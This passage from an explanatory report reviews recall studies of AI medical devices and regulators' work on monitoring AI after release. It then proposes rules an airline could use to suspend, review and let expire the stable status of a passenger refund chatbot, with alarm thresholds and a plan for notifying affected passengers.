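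### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide some of the best public records of AI products that went wrong after release. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a prospective test on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

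A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. It found a similar pattern in the raw figures but a weaker one after adjustment.

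| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

After adjusting for other differences between the devices, Ren and colleagues found that missing information was associated with a 39% higher risk of recall at any given time, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. They counted this as evidence because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. The type of product mattered more, as manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

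Recall figures also depend on somebody finding the fault. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that these companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. A device that few people use and nobody monitors may never be recalled, however bad it is.

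The two studies make it likely, but do not prove, that testing before release prevents some later failures. They give the airline stronger evidence than that for watching the first year closely. In the study by Ren and colleagues, half of the recalls came within about 15 months of approval. The problems reported for the devices recalled most often concerned how people used them, including in ways the manufacturer had not expected. A refund assistant has the same kind of problem when passengers ask it about lost luggage.

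Most of these devices also have little good evidence to compare later results with. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025. The three in the title had evaluations that measured results such as deaths or readmissions.

### Official work on monitoring

Regulators have not yet settled on how AI should be monitored after release. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance declines, but stressed that it was not guidance. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade association AdvaMed replied that existing quality rules were enough and that the agency should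 not build a new system for AI. In its *Washington Download* (2025), the medical informatics association AMIA instead supported continuous monitoring and data sharing between institutions.

The FDA followed this in August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's main ideas. Manufacturers might have clinicians review samples of a device's output as well as rerunning benchmarks. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger, and how a manufacturer should detect changes in another company's model. The paper does not commit the agency to any policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds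 of comments.

That exchange is attractive for products whose errors are easy to find and reverse. For example, an airline that wrongly refuses a passenger a refund can pay her later. The exchange is much less attractive when the harm is permanent, or when the promised monitoring may never happen, as with the overdue safety studies of approved drugs.

In December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. National data on how AI devices perform are therefore at least a year away, although more than 1,600 authorised devices are already available.

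The NIST report covers AI more broadly. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do after finding an anomaly. The report collects these views but doesn't test any monitoring method or provide an approved alarm threshold, so an airline has to set its own threshold and record its reasons.

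### Suspension, review and expiry

The airline should write its rules for withdrawal before promotion, when nobody yet has a stable label to defend. It could use the following.

| Event | What happens to the status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The provider switches to a model the airline has not tested | Suspended at once | Duty manager |
| Staff confirm that one fault is causing repeated serious errors | Suspended at once for the affected topic | Duty manager |
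| The assistant reveals another passenger's booking | Suspended at once, and the assistant goes offline | Duty manager |
| Nobody reviews any conversations for two weeks | Suspended until reviews resume and the backlog is clear | Automatic |
| 20 wrong answers in a week, or a cumulative sum of 8 | Review within five working days | Head of customer relations |
| Four serious errors in a week's sample | Review within five working days | Head of customer relations |
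| Partner flights pass 15% of conversations | Review within five working days | Head of customer relations |
| Six months pass, or the provider retires the model | Expires unless renewed | Automatic |

A missed review belongs on the list because stable status includes a promise that someone is monitoring the application. If missed reviews didn't count, an airline could avoid every alarm by cutting the reviewers' hours.

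An alarm for wrong answers starts a review instead of an immediate suspension, because about one alarm a year will be false. The review needs fresh evidence, so staff could check another 400 random conversations and suspend the status if 32 or more answers are wrong. This takes two people most of a week. An assistant whose error rate is still the normal 6% would fail this second test about 6% of the time, and one whose rate is 10% would pass about 7% of the time. With about one false alarm a year, an assistant that has not got worse would lose its status by chance about once in 17 years. If the reviewers find a common cause, such as a missing page, they should send that topic to human agents without waiting for the count.

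An expiry date guards against declines too slow to trigger an alarm. Unlike accelerated drug approval, it also puts the burden on those who want to keep the status. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI devices, whose clearance would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied confirming data. After six months with the same version, the airline would have 5,200 reviewed conversations. It could renew the status if they contained no more than 17 serious errors, which would put the rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2% would almost always pass, while one at 0.4% would fail about three times in four. An airline whose observed error rate stays near 0.4% should start improving the assistant well before the expiry date.

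For hospitals, Schabacker asked who has the authority to act. Somebody must be able to override the system immediately, somebody must be able to suspend it more widely, and somebody must decide when it is safe to use again. At the airline, restoring the status should take longer than suspending it and require approval from the head of customer relations, because a mistaken suspension wastes staff time, while a mistaken restoration exposes passengers to the same fault again.

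### What passengers need to know

A notice on the chat page should state the affected topic, when the problem began if the airline knows, and how to reach a person. A vague notice such as "We are making improvements" would give passengers no reason to doubt what they read.

People who have already left the page are harder to reach. If the error rate rose to 10% and detection took 1.9 weeks, the assistant would have about 37,000 conversations in that time and give 3,700 wrong answers. Reviewers would have read fewer than 400 of the conversations, so the airline wouldn't know who most of the affected passengers were. If the fault concerns one topic, the airline can search its logs and write to everyone who asked about it. Otherwise it may have to write to everyone who used the assistant during that period. It should also extend the deadline for claims, since some passengers will have missed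 it because of what the assistant told them.

### The incentive to keep the label

Stable status saves the airline money, and the people who would report a problem usually work for those who benefit from the saving. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned competitive pressure, a lack of incentives to report incidents, and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it.

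Lenient grading can delay the alarm even when reviewers are honest. If they give the assistant the benefit of the doubt on one wrong answer in four, a true error rate of 10% looks like 7.5%, and the weekly alarm takes almost nine weeks to go off instead of two. About 6,900 extra passengers get wrong answers before it does, compared with 1,500 under strict grading. To guard against this, the airline can have software choose the sample and somebody outside the team regrade 20 of the conversations each week. It should also avoid rewarding managers for months without a suspension.

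Withdrawal also does harm, which is a fair reason to hesitate. If the airline has kept only 30 of the roughly 90 agents it would need to replace the assistant, they can handle about 6,700 of the 20,000 conversations each week. Switching the assistant off would leave the other 13,300 passengers waiting. At an error rate of 10%, the assistant would have answered all 20,000 passengers, 2,000 of them wrongly. For many passengers, an answer with a clear warning is better than no answer, especially if a deadline is close.

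Withdrawing the status therefore shouldn't automatically mean switching the assistant off. In most cases the airline can put back the experimental notice, send the affected topic to agents and leave the rest running. Answering bereavement questions, for example, would take about three full-time agents. Switching the assistant off is right when a warning can't protect people, such as when the assistant reveals other passengers' bookings.

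If the airline decides to retire the assistant for good, it has time to do so carefully. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends telling everyone affected beforehand, tracing which other systems use the output, and phasing out a critical system gradually, because somebody may rely on it without the team's knowledge. For instance, a travel agent's website might be sending customers to the chat page. Announcing the retirement in advance would give the agent a chance to tell the airline while the assistant is still running.
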